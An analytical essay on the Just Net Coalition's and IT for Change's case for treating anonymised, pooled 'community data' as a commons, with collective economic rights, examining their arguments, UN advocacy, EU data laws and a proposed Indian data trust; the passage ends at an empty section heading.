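# The Just Net Coalition and IT for Change on data as a commons and collective economic rights over data

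## The Just Net Coalition, IT for Change and their claim about data

The Just Net Coalition is a global network of civil society organisations and individuals that campaigns on the governance of the internet and the wider digital economy. Its founders met in New Delhi in February 2014 and agreed the Delhi Declaration for a Just and Equitable Internet, which sets out its principles. The coalition's goals are democracy, human rights and social justice, according to IT for Change's *Just Net Coalition- Delhi Declaration*. IT for Change, a non-profit that has worked from Bengaluru since 2000, is a founding member. The two organisations hold that data is an economic resource, like land and capital. In their view, the people and communities the data describes have the first right to decide how it is used and to benefit from it, ahead of the companies that collect it.

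Parminder Jeet Singh did most to develop this argument while he was executive director of IT for Change. He has since left the post. The World Economic Forum's *Parminder Jeet Singh*, a profile page with a 2024 copyright notice, lists him as a "Digital Society Researcher" who was director "till recently", and by August 2025 Anita Gurumurthy was signing the organisation's submissions as executive director. Aspen Digital's *Parminder Singh*, an older biography, records his work on the first Digital Economy Report of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and on the first draft of an Indian e-commerce policy. He later sat on the expert committee that wrote India's proposals on non-personal data.

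Singh wrote the long theoretical paper, *Data and Digital Intelligence Commons*, alone. He and Gurumurthy condensed it into a policy brief for an Indian research network, *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law* (Singh and Gurumurthy 2020), which is the clearest short statement of the position. The coalition wrote its 2019 Digital Justice Manifesto collectively, with Singh among the authors. Gurumurthy wrote the 2025 and 2026 UN submissions with help from colleagues.

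### Four kinds of data

Singh and Gurumurthy sort data by where it comes from and who should hold the economic rights to it. With a ride-hailing company, for example, a passenger's trip history is personal data because it identifies her, and she should hold most of the rights to it. A city's register of roads and speed limits is public data because a government agency produced it, and the government holds the rights. The company's internal accounts are private data because they arise wholly or mostly inside the company, which may keep them to itself.

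The remaining data is the record of how traffic moves through the city, pooled from many thousands of trips and without names. The brief calls this community data, which is non-personal data that comes from a group of people or from the things and natural phenomena around them. Non-personal data either never concerned an identifiable person or has been anonymised. Local weather readings would also count as community data.

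The brief is almost wholly about this last kind. Singh and Gurumurthy thought that the debate over personal data was going well enough without them, but that nobody had settled who holds the rights to pooled, anonymous data. They expected such data to matter more as the digital economy moved from targeted advertising to AI. The border between private and community data is unclear, however. Data is private if a company "substantially" created it, and a ride-hailing company could say that no traffic record would exist without its app and servers. Singh and Gurumurthy accept that a company's claim grows stronger the more it processes the data, but they don't say at what point it outweighs the community's claim.

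### Default ownership

Singh bases the argument for changing who controls community data on economic history. In *It's time to talk about data politics and economic rights*, an interview published by the Latin American news agency ALAI in April 2020, he said that feudal societies organised themselves around land, and industrial societies around capital and later intellectual property. He said that data will have that place in a digital society, and that control over it will decide who gets the wealth. The interviewer, the journalist Sally Burch, sits on the coalition's steering committee, so her questions are friendly, though she does raise the main objections. The brief adds UNCTAD's figure that the United States and China account for 90 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms. This shows that the market is concentrated, but not that data, rather than cheap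 capital or an early start, is the cause.

Privacy law gives a person some control over data that identifies her, but on Singh's account no law assigns the economic value of pooled data to anyone, so the company that collects the data takes that value. It keeps the data on its own servers behind technical barriers and needs no statute to shut others out. Singh and Gurumurthy see this as a reversal of the older dispute over intellectual property. Ideas are easy to copy, so corporations wanted laws to stop the copying, and many public-interest groups resisted. Data is locked up from the start, so corporations are content to have no law, and public-interest groups now need one.

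Singh compared the situation to the gold rush in the Americas, where nobody had allocated the mines and rival gangs settled ownership by gun-power. With data, technical control takes the place of guns. He told ALAI that company representatives almost always end up arguing that the data is their property because they put effort into collecting it. He calls the result default ownership, meaning that collectors gain control in practice because no law gives the economic rights to anyone else.

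Default ownership of data becomes harder to change over time. Companies collect more data through free services and through the AI tools they give away, since users bring their own data to these tools. Hospitals, shops and transport firms then build their operations around these arrangements. Default ownership eventually works as property law, even if no parliament voted for it, because a legislature would have to undo too much investment to change it.

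Companies answer that anyone else is free to collect the same data. Singh and Gurumurthy reply that collection runs through platforms close to natural monopolies, such as Google's search engine and maps or Amazon's marketplace. A newcomer would need the data to build the platform that collects it. That seems right for search and maps, but it is less convincing for weather or soil, which a second company can measure with its own sensors.

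The Just Net Coalition and IT for Change also do not expect companies to share their most important data voluntarily. Uber and Facebook have released some data for public use, and the self-driving car company Waymo has released training data. But the British, French and Indian AI strategies wanted data sharing to strengthen domestic competitors, which gives dominant companies a strong reason to refuse.

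The weakest step is the claim that the law is silent, and the best evidence against it comes from IT for Change. In *Track 3*, a submission to a UN working group, Gurumurthy (2025) blames trade secrets protection for letting the first platforms control society's data in perpetuity. If she is right, the law has helped data collectors all along, and the picture of a lawless goldfield is misleading. A new right for communities would then not be enough without limits on companies' existing trade secrets protection, and Gurumurthy now asks for both.

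Some civil society groups share this diagnosis but dislike the word "ownership". They doubt that anyone can own data, and they fear that a property right in it will end up with the companies, as they think happened with intellectual property. Another worry is that owners can normally sell what they own, so a community that owned its data outright could sign it away for good.

Singh conceded much of this to ALAI. He said that only physical objects can be owned in the full sense, and that a better term may turn up. He uses "ownership" to mean primary economic rights, the first claim to decide on data and benefit from it, which leaves room for other users to have rights too. His model is the common property that the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied, such as a pasture shared by villagers. He thinks many community rights should be inalienable, so that a community could license its data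 but not sell it, much as people may not sell themselves into slavery.

Singh kept the word "ownership" anyway because it is blunt. He argued that a softer phrase such as "right to use" lets the conversation drift back to privacy, while "ownership" is clearly a claim to economic rights. This is a campaigner's reason, and it only partly answers the fear about companies. Singh can say that companies already have the data and would gain little more from a law. But legal ownership is harder to take away than mere possession, and if data can be owned, companies will claim it themselves, citing the effort of collecting it. IT for Change has since used the word less prominently, and Gurumurthy's recent submissions refer mostly to "societal" and "collective" rights.

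### The Digital Justice Manifesto

The Just Net Coalition put the claim into a political programme, the *Digital justice manifesto* (2019), at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN conference, in Berlin on 25 November 2019. Eight of the manifesto's sixteen principles concern data, five concern software and platforms, and three concern democratic control of all of these. The principles on software and platforms include demands to break up global data monopolies and run key platforms as public utilities.

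Under Principle 1, data about us and "intelligence about us" belong to us both as individuals and as communities. This goes further than the policy brief from two months later because it covers both personal data and the insights companies derive from data, some of which they could keep under the brief.

In principle 4, the coalition calls for data commons but rejects open access because data about a group can harm that group. It likens data to a common-pool resource such as a fishery, which is hard to keep people out of and which overuse can deplete. The coalition bases this on how monopoly-prone businesses use data in practice, but the comparison is awkward because copying a dataset uses nothing up. The original wording also called for treating data commons as public goods. In economics, a public good, unlike a fishery, is not diminished by one person's use. The coalition dropped the phrase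 about public goods from the revised text it sent to UNCTAD a few months later.

Under Principle 5, data trusts, shared data infrastructures and regulated markets should manage the sharing, which would be compulsory where appropriate. Businesses would receive enough incentive to keep collecting data. Principle 6, the most concrete of the sixteen, would give drivers on a taxi platform, traders on an e-commerce site and farmers on an agricultural platform primary economic rights over the data they contribute. They could claim seats on the platform's board, or pool their data and start a cooperative. Singh suggested to ALAI that Uber drivers in a city might elect union leaders to make decisions about the data they produce while driving. Passengers produce the same data by riding, but the principle doesn't specify how to weigh their interest against the drivers'.

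Principle 8 makes the nation the claimant. Under it, the "data-owning national community" decides on what terms data may cross the border, and the country of origin keeps primary jurisdiction over the data wherever a company stores it. That jurisdiction covers economic rights as well as privacy, and governments would recognise one another's claims by agreement. Singh and Gurumurthy frame this claim in terms of sovereignty, saying that data generated and collected within a country belongs collectively to that country, subject to the rights of private data holders.

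This conflicts with trade policy. Canada, for example, seeks binding clauses in trade agreements that forbid countries from restricting cross-border data flows or requiring data to stay in the country, with room for legitimate public policy. Gurumurthy (2026), in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary*, argues that such clauses restrict poorer countries' policy choices too early. Their data flows to a few firms in the North with the computing power to use it, and comes back as services they have to pay for. She wants data flows excluded from trade negotiations altogether. The International Chamber of Commerce calls the choice between open flows and national control a false dichotomy, and supporters of open flows cite OECD and World Trade Organization projections of higher GDP. Higher GDP would not resolve Gurumurthy's objection, which is about who captures the gains.

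The harder problem is that the claim gives a driver's data both to the drivers, under principle 6, and to the nation, under principle 8, and a union and a government may want opposite things. Principle 2 asks for protection against abuse by the state, but Gurumurthy cites Iran's submission in support of collective rights over data, and Iran pairs those rights with the digital sovereignty of states. A government can use that language to take control of data about its citizens without giving them any say in it. Singh was open about the national motive. He told Burch that the two reasons for choosing the ownership framing were the weak position of developing countries in digital trade and people's rights against corporations.

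### At the United Nations

The Just Net Coalition submitted the revised manifesto to UNCTAD's expert group on e-commerce as its *Contribution to the 29 May-1 April 2020 meeting of the UNCTAD IGE* (2020); the session took place that October. For its next campaign, the coalition joined the Global Digital Justice Forum, a larger alliance of development organisations, trade unions and feminist groups, including Oxfam International and Public Services International. The alliance sought to influence the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy then in preparation. In its *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, it asked governments to recognise that communities and peoples have a "sovereign right" to own, control and profit from their data. It also asked them to reject the "equal footing" model of negotiation, which it believed gives large technology companies an illegitimate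 role in the talks.

The Compact that governments adopted in September 2024 had a different emphasis. The Datasphere Initiative, which works on data governance, summarised it as treating cross-border data flows as a key driver of the digital economy, with privacy and security as safeguards. CCIA (2024), an American industry association, welcomed the language on data flows. The coalition's side got a process, in the form of a working group on data governance. Paragraph 48 of the Compact, reproduced in ITU's *Interoperable data governance*, asks a UN commission on science and technology to set up the group and invites the group to recommend "equitable and interoperable" arrangements. Sharing the benefits of data is one of its four themes. The group has 27 states and 27 non-state members, according to UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, which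 is close to the format the alliance had wanted governments to reject. Gurumurthy took one of the seats. At the first meeting, in May 2025, she and the Gambia pressed for explicit references to data stewardship, sovereignty and remedies for unequal power, according to the chair's summary from UNCTAD.

The same alliance campaigned in 2025 on WSIS+20, the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. APC, a partner in the campaign, reported that more than 70 organisations had endorsed the alliance's call to action by the middle of the year. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum calls for structural reforms, public financing* lists demands including community stewardship of data commons, a tax on dominant internet companies and a global task force on financing. Governments adopted the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*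 by consensus on 17 December 2025. It includes a reduced form of the task force, in which UN agencies will study financing gaps "within existing resources" and report in 2027. Its passage on the policy environment for digital development mentions data protection, consumer rights and intellectual property, but not collective rights in data.

The working group is their remaining chance to advance this claim. UNCTAD convened it in June 2026 to discuss a first draft of its report to the General Assembly, and the United Nations timetable lists an eighth meeting for early November. IT for Change's fullest recent statement is the paper that Gurumurthy sent the group in January 2026. She proposes "data flows with data rights" in place of "data free flow with trust", the slogan that Canada and others favour. Those rights include a community's right to be represented in datasets and to opt out of them.

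In her 2025 submission, Gurumurthy also moved away from the four kinds of data. She argued that regulators should look at what someone does with data rather than at its type, because modern analysis can produce sensitive conclusions from harmless-looking records and profiles of vulnerable groups from anonymous totals. This is a problem for the 2020 brief, whose category of community data needs a firm line between personal and non-personal data. It also means that a person can be harmed by the use of data that was never about her, and that consent could not have protected her because nobody had to ask for it.

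## Why they hold that individual consent is not enough

Data protection law mostly works through individual choice. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that wants to use data identifying a person needs her consent or another legal ground. She can also ask for a copy, withdraw her data or take it to another provider. In *Economic Governance of Data*, Singh and Gurumurthy (2021) want to keep these rights but argue that they barely change who owns data by default. The paper is a discussion draft with many citations missing, so some of its factual claims have little support.

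### What one person's data is worth

The only economic right that Singh and Gurumurthy find in privacy law is portability, the right to take one's data to another provider. It covers a person's own records, but AI developers get most of their value from aggregate data, which is pooled from many people or things for the patterns it shows. A passenger who leaves a ride-hailing app can take her trip history, but the company keeps what it has learned about the city from millions of trips and owes her nothing for it. In *A Primer on Data and Economic Justice*, Singh and Gurumurthy (2022) add, without giving figures, that people have hardly used portability.

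Another idea is to pay people for their data, as California's governor proposed in 2019 with a "data dividend." Singh and Gurumurthy think this would fail whether the company used the data to tailor its service to the person who sold it or added it to a pool. They compare tailoring to telling a shop assistant what kind of washing machine you need. You get the right machine and the shop gets a sale. If the shop had to pay you for the information, it would add the cost to the price. If the exchange is unfair because the company is much stronger, payment would make it worse, since people would hand over more data.

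One person's records add almost nothing to the data a company has already pooled, so the company will pay almost nothing for them. The sale also affects people who had no part in it, because the company can use the pooled data to learn about everyone who resembles the sellers, including those who refused to sell. Economists call this a negative externality, a harm that a deal imposes on outsiders.

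In an invented example, a ride-hailing platform offers each of its 10,000 drivers in a city 500 rupees for their trip data. It uses the pooled data to work out the lowest pay that drivers will accept at each hour and place, then cuts each driver's yearly earnings by 2,000 rupees. If the others sell, a driver who refuses still loses 2,000 rupees, because the platform can predict her behaviour from theirs. If she sells too, she loses 1,500. If nobody else sells, selling still leaves her 500 rupees better off, because one driver's data is too little to set pay with.

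Each driver therefore gains by selling, whether or not the others sell, so all of them sell. The platform pays out 5 million rupees and saves 20 million, so the drivers together lose 15 million that year. If the platform makes only one payment and the drivers' lower pay continues, they lose 20 million in every later year. Clearer consent forms wouldn't help, because a driver who understood all of this would still sell.

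### What privacy law leaves out

The platform in the example doesn't need drivers' names. Once it has anonymised and pooled the trips, no record belongs to any one driver, so no driver has an individual right to withdraw her data or share in its value. Singh and Gurumurthy say that companies already anonymise data to escape individual rights. They offer no evidence of this motive, and companies also anonymise data to protect people's privacy. Whatever the motive, the gap in individual rights remains, because anonymising data can protect a driver's privacy and still leave her poorer.

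Privacy law also leaves out many small businesses. An Uber driver can use the GDPR because the driver is a natural person, but a trader who sells on Amazon through a registered company may not be able to, even though the platform can use data against her in the same way. Restaurant owners told the Competition Commission of India that food delivery platforms would not share data about the restaurants' customers. According to Singh and Gurumurthy, the platforms use this data to set up delivery-only kitchens that compete with the restaurants. The two would therefore count businesses and groups, as well as individuals, as data subjects, meaning those the data is about.

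### Markets, intermediaries and competition law

Singh and Gurumurthy expect open data markets to help the largest platforms most, because those platforms have the most money and could buy data they cannot yet collect themselves.

Intermediaries are independent firms that manage a person's data for them, such as India's Account Aggregators for financial records. The authors find them useful but doubt that many people will choose them. People hand over data when they use Google or Facebook, and these companies can keep them by offering small conveniences or making it difficult to leave. The authors would rather ban the largest platforms from collecting data directly, so that all of it had to pass through independent intermediaries. That would be a drastic change, but it would not require anyone to own the data.

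In a data cooperative, members manage their data together. Under the GDPR they can combine their individual rights over personal data, but they have no such rights over anonymised data, and a platform can refuse to deal with them. Getting people to join is also hard. Singh and Gurumurthy compare this to a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. All the traders on a platform might gain if they moved their data to a shared pool, but the move isn't worth the trouble for any one of them. Trade unions faced a similar problem, and Singh and Gurumurthy conclude from their experience that collective action needs institutions to support it.

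Competition law can force a dominant company to share data only if the data is important for success in the market and rivals cannot buy or collect anything similar. A German analysis that Singh and Gurumurthy quote found that both conditions rarely hold at once. Cases also take years and deal with one company at a time, after the damage is done. Competition authorities look at rivals within a market, while a platform runs the market in which its traders compete. These problems support setting rules in advance, but those rules need not include collective rights.

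### Europe's data laws

The draft Data Governance Act, one of two sets of rules the European Commission proposed in late 2020, set standards for neutral intermediaries and provided for data cooperatives, but it created no new right to data. Singh and Gurumurthy thought it repeated the GDPR's mistake of relying on individuals to choose a better service. The draft also gave independent intermediaries duties that did not apply to Google and Facebook, which collect and use data within one business.

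They were more hopeful about the draft Digital Markets Act, which applied to the largest platforms. It gave business users free, real-time access to the data they and their customers generated, including aggregate data, and let them take data elsewhere. It also barred platforms from using that data to compete with them. But the authors noticed that a platform could still use the data to weaken its users' bargaining position, as happens to the drivers in the invented example.

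Singh and Gurumurthy suggested that Uber drivers in a city could form a cooperative under the Data Governance Act and claim their aggregate data under the Digital Markets Act. They thought this would give drivers control over how Uber used the data and make them, in practice, co-owners of the platform. But access to the data is much weaker than control over it. Drivers could use a copy to check their pay or help a rival app, while Uber would still have its own copy, its app and its passengers. The Digital Markets Act also binds only companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, and the first designations, in September 2023, included Amazon but not Uber.

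In 2021 Singh and Gurumurthy also interpreted the drafts as granting a collective right, arguing that no single trader could properly claim data pooled from all the others. By 2022 they had mostly abandoned this interpretation, concluding that both laws, and the newer draft Data Act, gave access rights only to individuals and single businesses.

The final laws did not change that. The Digital Markets Act kept the right of access and the ban on using business users' data to compete with them. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected devices, such as cars and farm machines, obtain the data their devices produce and share it with a repair firm or another service. A driver could use the Data Act to get data about her car from the manufacturer, but not trip data from Uber's app. None of the three laws gives a group a right over aggregate data about its members.

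The EU is now revising two of the three. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law, would merge the Data Governance Act into the Data Act. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, governments could demand company data only in public emergencies, and companies could refuse to disclose data where they saw a substantial risk to trade secrets. A draft opinion for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) would let companies refuse only as a last resort. Registration for intermediaries would become voluntary, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the package shifts control towards the companies that hold data.

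Member states agreed on their position in October 2026, and Parliament should settle its own in February, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that. The existing laws remain in force in the meantime.

### Collective ownership or rules on use

The critique makes a strong case that individual consent cannot prevent some collective harms, but it does not follow that groups need to own the data. In the invented example, a law against using trip data to push down pay would protect the drivers, who could then sell their data and keep the 500 rupees. A minimum rate per kilometre or a union strong enough to bargain over pay would also protect them.

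Suppose the same data also helps the platform reduce empty driving and save 10 million rupees a year. A ban on harmful uses would leave the platform with all of that gain, while drivers with a collective right over the data could demand a share. The case for collective economic rights therefore also depends on the claim that people should, in fairness, share in the wealth made from data about them. A tax could also redistribute some of the gain, but the government would decide how to spend the money.

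The EU has chosen to regulate how data is used in platform work. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to process workers' private conversations, among other data, and requires a human to make decisions on dismissal. Such rules depend on governments implementing them. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws by the eve of the 2 December 2026 deadline. Rules on use are also hard to enforce if only the platform can see the data, which is a good reason to give workers collective access to it, even without ownership.

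The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen agrees that the problem is collective but draws a different conclusion. In *Data as Property?* (2020), she argues that companies value data about one person because it lets them make inferences about others, so no individual can decide alone how companies should use it. She rejects individual property rights and wages for data because hundreds of millions of sellers would face a few large buyers, and people who needed the money would be under the most pressure to give up their privacy. Payment could also make later uses look legitimate. She cites the American immigration agency ICE, which bought access to location data from millions of phones to find people to arrest. Paying the phones' owners would not have helped the people ICE was looking for.

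Viljoen also finds rights to refuse, like those in the GDPR, insufficient because they don't redistribute wealth and could block data collection that public healthcare or housing needs. She wants democratic control over the purposes of data collection, and her examples include Barcelona's civic data trust and worker-run data collectives.

Viljoen's position is closer to Singh and Gurumurthy's than the title of her essay suggests. All three reject letting individuals sell their data, and Viljoen accepts that a democratic body might hold data as common property. But she thinks the legal label matters less than who governs the data, whereas Singh insisted on "ownership". The ICE example is a problem for his position because a community with the first right to benefit from location data could also license it to the police, so collective rights would still need limits on how the data is used.

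The EU's Database Directive created a special property right for those who invested in compiling databases, but in 2005 the European Commission found that the right had no proven effect on database production. Singh and Gurumurthy use this finding to argue against exclusive rights for companies. It shows that a new right in data may not have the expected economic effect, though it isn't direct evidence against the shared rights they propose.

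### What individual rights still do

Singh and Gurumurthy want a collective right "over the top of, and not at the expense of" individual ones. Under their proposal, a person could not hand her own rights over to a cooperative. They also link prior consent to the Indian expert committee's proposal to ask people before anonymising their data.

Individual rights have also achieved more than the authors expected. In 2021 they wrote that Uber drivers had tried to use the GDPR for economic ends, but the results were not very encouraging. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of almost €825 million against Uber for letting software dismiss drivers, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). Drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to defend themselves, Turki notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026). The Digital Omnibus is expected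 to weaken workers' data rights, according to a European Trade Union Institute study that Turki cites.

A newer case resembles the invented example. Worker Info Exchange International, a non-profit, has filed a collective action in Amsterdam on behalf of Uber drivers in seven European countries. It claims that Uber's pay and work allocation systems have cost affected drivers in Britain an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). The drivers are relying on privacy law (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*). That law can apply to a pay offer made to an identifiable driver, even if the platform learned what to offer from anonymous data. It would be much harder to use against a platform that used the same data to lower the standard rate for everyone.

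## How community rights over data are meant to work

If individual consent cannot protect people from what companies do with pooled data, someone other than the individual has to hold rights over it. Singh and Gurumurthy propose giving those rights to communities. They draw on Elinor Ostrom's finding that villagers and fishers often manage a shared resource well without private owners or direct state control.

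### Data as a common-pool resource

Economists call a resource excludable if its holder can stop others from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. A sandwich is both. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is rival but not easily excludable. A club good, such as a film-streaming service, is excludable but not rival, since an extra viewer leaves no less for the others.

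In the 2020 brief, Singh and Gurumurthy put community data in the same class as the fishery. They argue that data works inside a digital system, alongside equipment and system controls that are rival and excludable, so it is "neither adequately non-rival nor non-excludable". They add that depletion, congestion and pollution can reduce its value. They give no examples, but one would be a tip about a quiet street, which becomes worthless if every driver in the city gets it and the street fills up.

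The classification is questionable on both properties. Companies easily keep others out of their data, and the complaint about default ownership depends on this. If data were also rival, it would be an ordinary private good, like the sandwich. But Singh and Gurumurthy don't consistently claim that data is rival. In their 2021 paper, they call it "a non-rival good" to show that a company forced to share its data can still use it. WACC's *Data as public good, and the public sector*, an article with the same title as a chapter Singh published in January 2020, also calls data "prima facie a non-rival good". On that view, the data that companies hold is a club good.

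The brief cites the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova for its claim about rivalry. But in *Important questions to answer before talking of "data commons"*, a short paper for IT for Change, Purtova (2021) writes that data is not rival. The brief uses the phrase "rivalrous system resource", so perhaps the scarce thing is the whole system of users, platform and records. Ostrom's theory would then apply more to the platform than to the data that Singh and Gurumurthy want the platform to share.

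Purtova separates two meanings of "data commons". Some people use the term to say that data behaves like a fishery, and others use it to say that people should hold data in common, whatever its properties. Ostrom's rules come from research on resources like fisheries, and Purtova thinks that people who use the term in the second sense are wrong to borrow them without further argument. She allows that some rules may carry over, because both cases involve getting people to cooperate.

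Singh (2020) has a better argument, which doesn't depend on rivalry. *Economic Rights in a Data-Based Society*, his study about public sector workers, bases community rights on where data comes from and whom it describes. Natural resources belong to the owner of the place they come from, and he thinks much of society's data should too. Data also gives its holder detailed, constantly updated intelligence about a group, and therefore power over it. For example, he says somebody could use data about people from a religious minority in a particular neighbourhood to harm them.

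That is a strong reason to let a group block harmful uses, but a weaker reason to give it the profits. For example, a woman may be entitled to stop a stranger from using a dossier about her without being entitled to part of his income.

In *Data and Digital Intelligence Commons* (2019), Singh also applied Ostrom's framework for analysing how rules shape the use of a resource, though "somewhat summarily" by IT for Change's own description. He found that exclusive appropriation by companies performs poorly on all six of her criteria, which are economic efficiency, fiscal equivalence, redistributional equity, accountability, conformance to the values of local actors, and sustainability. Fiscal equivalence, for example, roughly means that benefits should match contributions, and Uber drivers supply much of the data without getting a share in its value.

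The verdict on efficiency is more doubtful. Singh credits platforms with organising whole sectors much more efficiently than older firms did, for example by finding a taxi its next passenger where the last trip ended. He can still argue that they waste money by each collecting the same data. But the 2020 brief reports no scores for community ownership on the six criteria, and a bad result for the present system doesn't show that community ownership would do better.

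Ostrom also drew up eight design principles for managing a commons, including clear group boundaries, rules that fit local conditions, a say for those the rules affect, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Singh and Gurumurthy list them as something to explore. In *Through thick and thin*, Fia and van Maanen (2025) point out that Ostrom did not intend her principles as a blueprint, though many writers on data use them as one. They also see a paradox in telling communities from above how to govern themselves.

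### Who would hold which rights

In *Economic Rights Over Data*, Singh and Vipra (2019) propose that the rights could be held by a nation, city, village or neighbourhood, or by a group of workers, traders or producers. The community could transfer some of its primary economic rights to others. If it kept them, its decision would override the collector's. This rule doesn't settle cases where two communities claim the same data.

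Singh extends the claim to ordinary employees. Their employer owns the workplace and the tools, and will say that wages already cover any data. Singh replies that a worker must supply new labour for each product, whereas data used to train a machine to do her job keeps its value, perhaps even after the machine has replaced her. He wants workers to have a lasting collective stake in the resulting products. At the very least, he argues, nobody should use those products to displace the workers whose data went into them. That would give workers something close to a veto over some kinds of automation.

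Companies that collect community data would become its custodians. They would keep their private data and have what Singh and Gurumurthy call usufruct rights, which let someone use a resource and keep what it yields without damaging it. Indian law gives forest communities rights of this kind. The limit is clear when a villager may gather fruit but not cut down the tree. For data, Singh and Gurumurthy count privacy harm and economic exploitation as damage, so in practice the right would work much like a rule against harmful uses. A platform that used drivers' trips to find the lowest pay they would accept, for example, would be in breach.

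Companies might also get exclusive use of some data for a limited time, as a reward for collecting it. Singh calls this a privilege under a community's licence because he doesn't want to give collectors a new property right. Where collection needs special investment, as with a network of weather stations, the company could receive a regulated price, much as an electricity generator does. Singh and Gurumurthy expect most platforms to need no payment because they gather data as a by-product of their service. That is plausible for raw trip records, but less so for data that a company has spent years cleaning and checking.

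Their argument about trade secrets is weaker. In 2021 they argued that community data can't be a trade secret because its sources are public and any similar business could collect it with enough effort. They pointed out that companies contradict themselves by telling rivals to collect the same data and then calling it secret. But saying that rivals could collect the data undercuts their own earlier argument that rivals could not. They try to resolve this by comparing data to a natural monopoly such as an electricity grid, which others could duplicate only at great waste. Duplicating a city's traffic data may likewise be possible but a waste of money. This is a reason to share the data, but it would apply whether or not a community owned it.

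### Lessons from forests, water and genes

The 2021 paper draws five principles from the laws that govern other community resources:

- A community has a right over resources collectively associated with it.
- Outsiders need its prior informed consent to use them.
- They must share the benefits with it.
- Somebody keeps a transparent record of the resources, to prevent misuse and help legitimate users.
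- The community takes part in governing them, for example through a trust.

The clearest model for consent and benefit sharing is the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement on genetic resources. Anyone who wants to use a plant's genes must get consent from the country or community associated with the plant, and share what they earn. In India, foreign parties need approval to use the country's biological resources, even for research.

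Traditional knowledge is a closer match because, like data, it is intangible. In 2008, the Indian state of Kerala adopted a policy placing traditional medicine in a "knowledge commons", which it distinguished from the public domain. Others could use the knowledge for free for non-commercial purposes if they credited the source, put any improvements back into the commons and did not patent them. Commercial users had to negotiate. Families who had handed down particular remedies kept some private claims.

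Water is a weaker analogy for community-owned data. The draft Indian water law that Singh and Gurumurthy quote describes water in its natural state as a common-pool resource "not amenable to ownership by the state, communities or persons". Under the draft, the state holds water in trust for everybody. This is a precedent for trusteeship, but it rules out for water the community ownership they propose for data.

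Another question is whether rights over a thing extend to information about it. Countries in the South, including India, argued that the Nagoya Protocol covers the gene sequences of their plants and animals. Northern countries and the International Chamber of Commerce replied that it covers only physical material. Singh and Gurumurthy find it odd that a community might have rights to data about its plants but none to data about its people. They note that the Human Genome Project put new sequences in the public domain within 24 hours, and that later debates turned to the consent of the communities those sequences came from. This is evidence that open access can be too simple a rule, at least for health data, though data on traffic speeds raises fewer of these concerns.

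The two authors also appeal to India's Constitution, which directs the state to distribute control of the "material resources of the community" for the common good. They rely on a statement in a 1978 Supreme Court case, State of Karnataka v Ranganatha Reddy, that these resources include everything of value or use in the material world. Justice Krishna Iyer made that statement in a separate opinion, and the majority declined to endorse everything he said on the subject.

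In November 2024, in Property Owners Association v State of Maharashtra, the Supreme Court rejected his broad reading. Seven of the nine judges held that some, but not all, private property can count as a material resource of the community. The relevant factors include the nature of the resource, its effect on the community's well-being, its scarcity and the consequences of leaving it concentrated in private hands. Concentration would favour including data, but scarcity would weigh against it because anyone can copy data. A government can still argue that data qualifies, but it can no longer assume so because data is valuable. Whether data qualifies would matter in court because another article protects laws that carry out this directive from some challenges based on equality and the freedom to do business.

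### The framework law and the National Data Trust

Singh and Gurumurthy proposed a National and Community Data (Protection and Sharing) Act to put these rights into practice. It would be a framework law like the EU's Water Framework Directive, setting general principles and leaving the details to later rules. A representative trustee would exercise each community's primary rights. For a town or village, the trustee could be the nearest unit of government. Later rules could require companies only to report what data they collect, or forbid them to collect certain kinds.

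Existing practices in a sector would remain lawful until the government wrote rules for it. This would make the Act less disruptive but leave companies in control of the data wherever officials were slow.

An independent National Data Trust would decide what companies have to share and rule on disputes, including who is the right trustee for a community. It could treat data in three ways:

- Companies would share some data for free, with users and on conditions that the Trust chose.
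- They would license some data to which they had added value on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, an arrangement familiar from patents on industry standards.
- They could sell other data in regulated markets.

The Trust could set different rules for small businesses, and a unit inside it would build the shared data infrastructure. The same organisation would write principles, judge disputes and run systems. Singh and Gurumurthy call the Trust independent, but they don't say who would appoint its members.

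The two want officials to hold data in trust for the community and answer to it. In their 2021 paper, they reject the simpler option of having the government take the data and compensate the companies, as it does with land for a road, because they think most data is nobody's private property and because this would give the state full control of detailed information about its citizens. A trust is better in principle, but with the local government as trustee, the same officials might control the data as under a government takeover, and the protection would depend on residents' ability to challenge them.

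### One city's commuting data

Singh explained the division of rights to ALAI with the example of real-time commuting data. Suppose a ride-hailing company records the position of every car and passenger. As long as the records identify people, they are personal data, which the proposed Act does not cover. The company then removes the identities and calculates the average speed on each stretch of road every five minutes. Singh holds that data with only this "first-level formatting" is still a community asset, so the city could demand it. The city might use it to time traffic lights, or give it to local firms that want to compete with the company.

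Next, the company combines the speeds with weather reports and a calendar of football matches to predict traffic jams. Because this takes skill and money, the Trust might let it charge a fair price for the forecasts. Finally, the company uses the forecasts to set fares and send cars where demand will rise. These inferences could be its private asset. Singh told ALAI that regulators would have to decide where along this chain the data stops belonging to the community, and that some data might belong partly to each side.

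Even the first step involves processing, since somebody has to remove the names and work out the averages. A company could also try to keep its data in a highly processed form to escape the duty to share. More seriously, this division conflicts with Singh's moral argument that a community should be the primary owner of the intelligence about itself. The forecasts and the fare system are that intelligence, and they give the company power over drivers and passengers. Under a rule based on processing, the city gets the road speeds, but the company may keep the forecasts and the fare system, which matter most. If the city took those as well, the company would have much less reason to build them.

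### Who counts as the community

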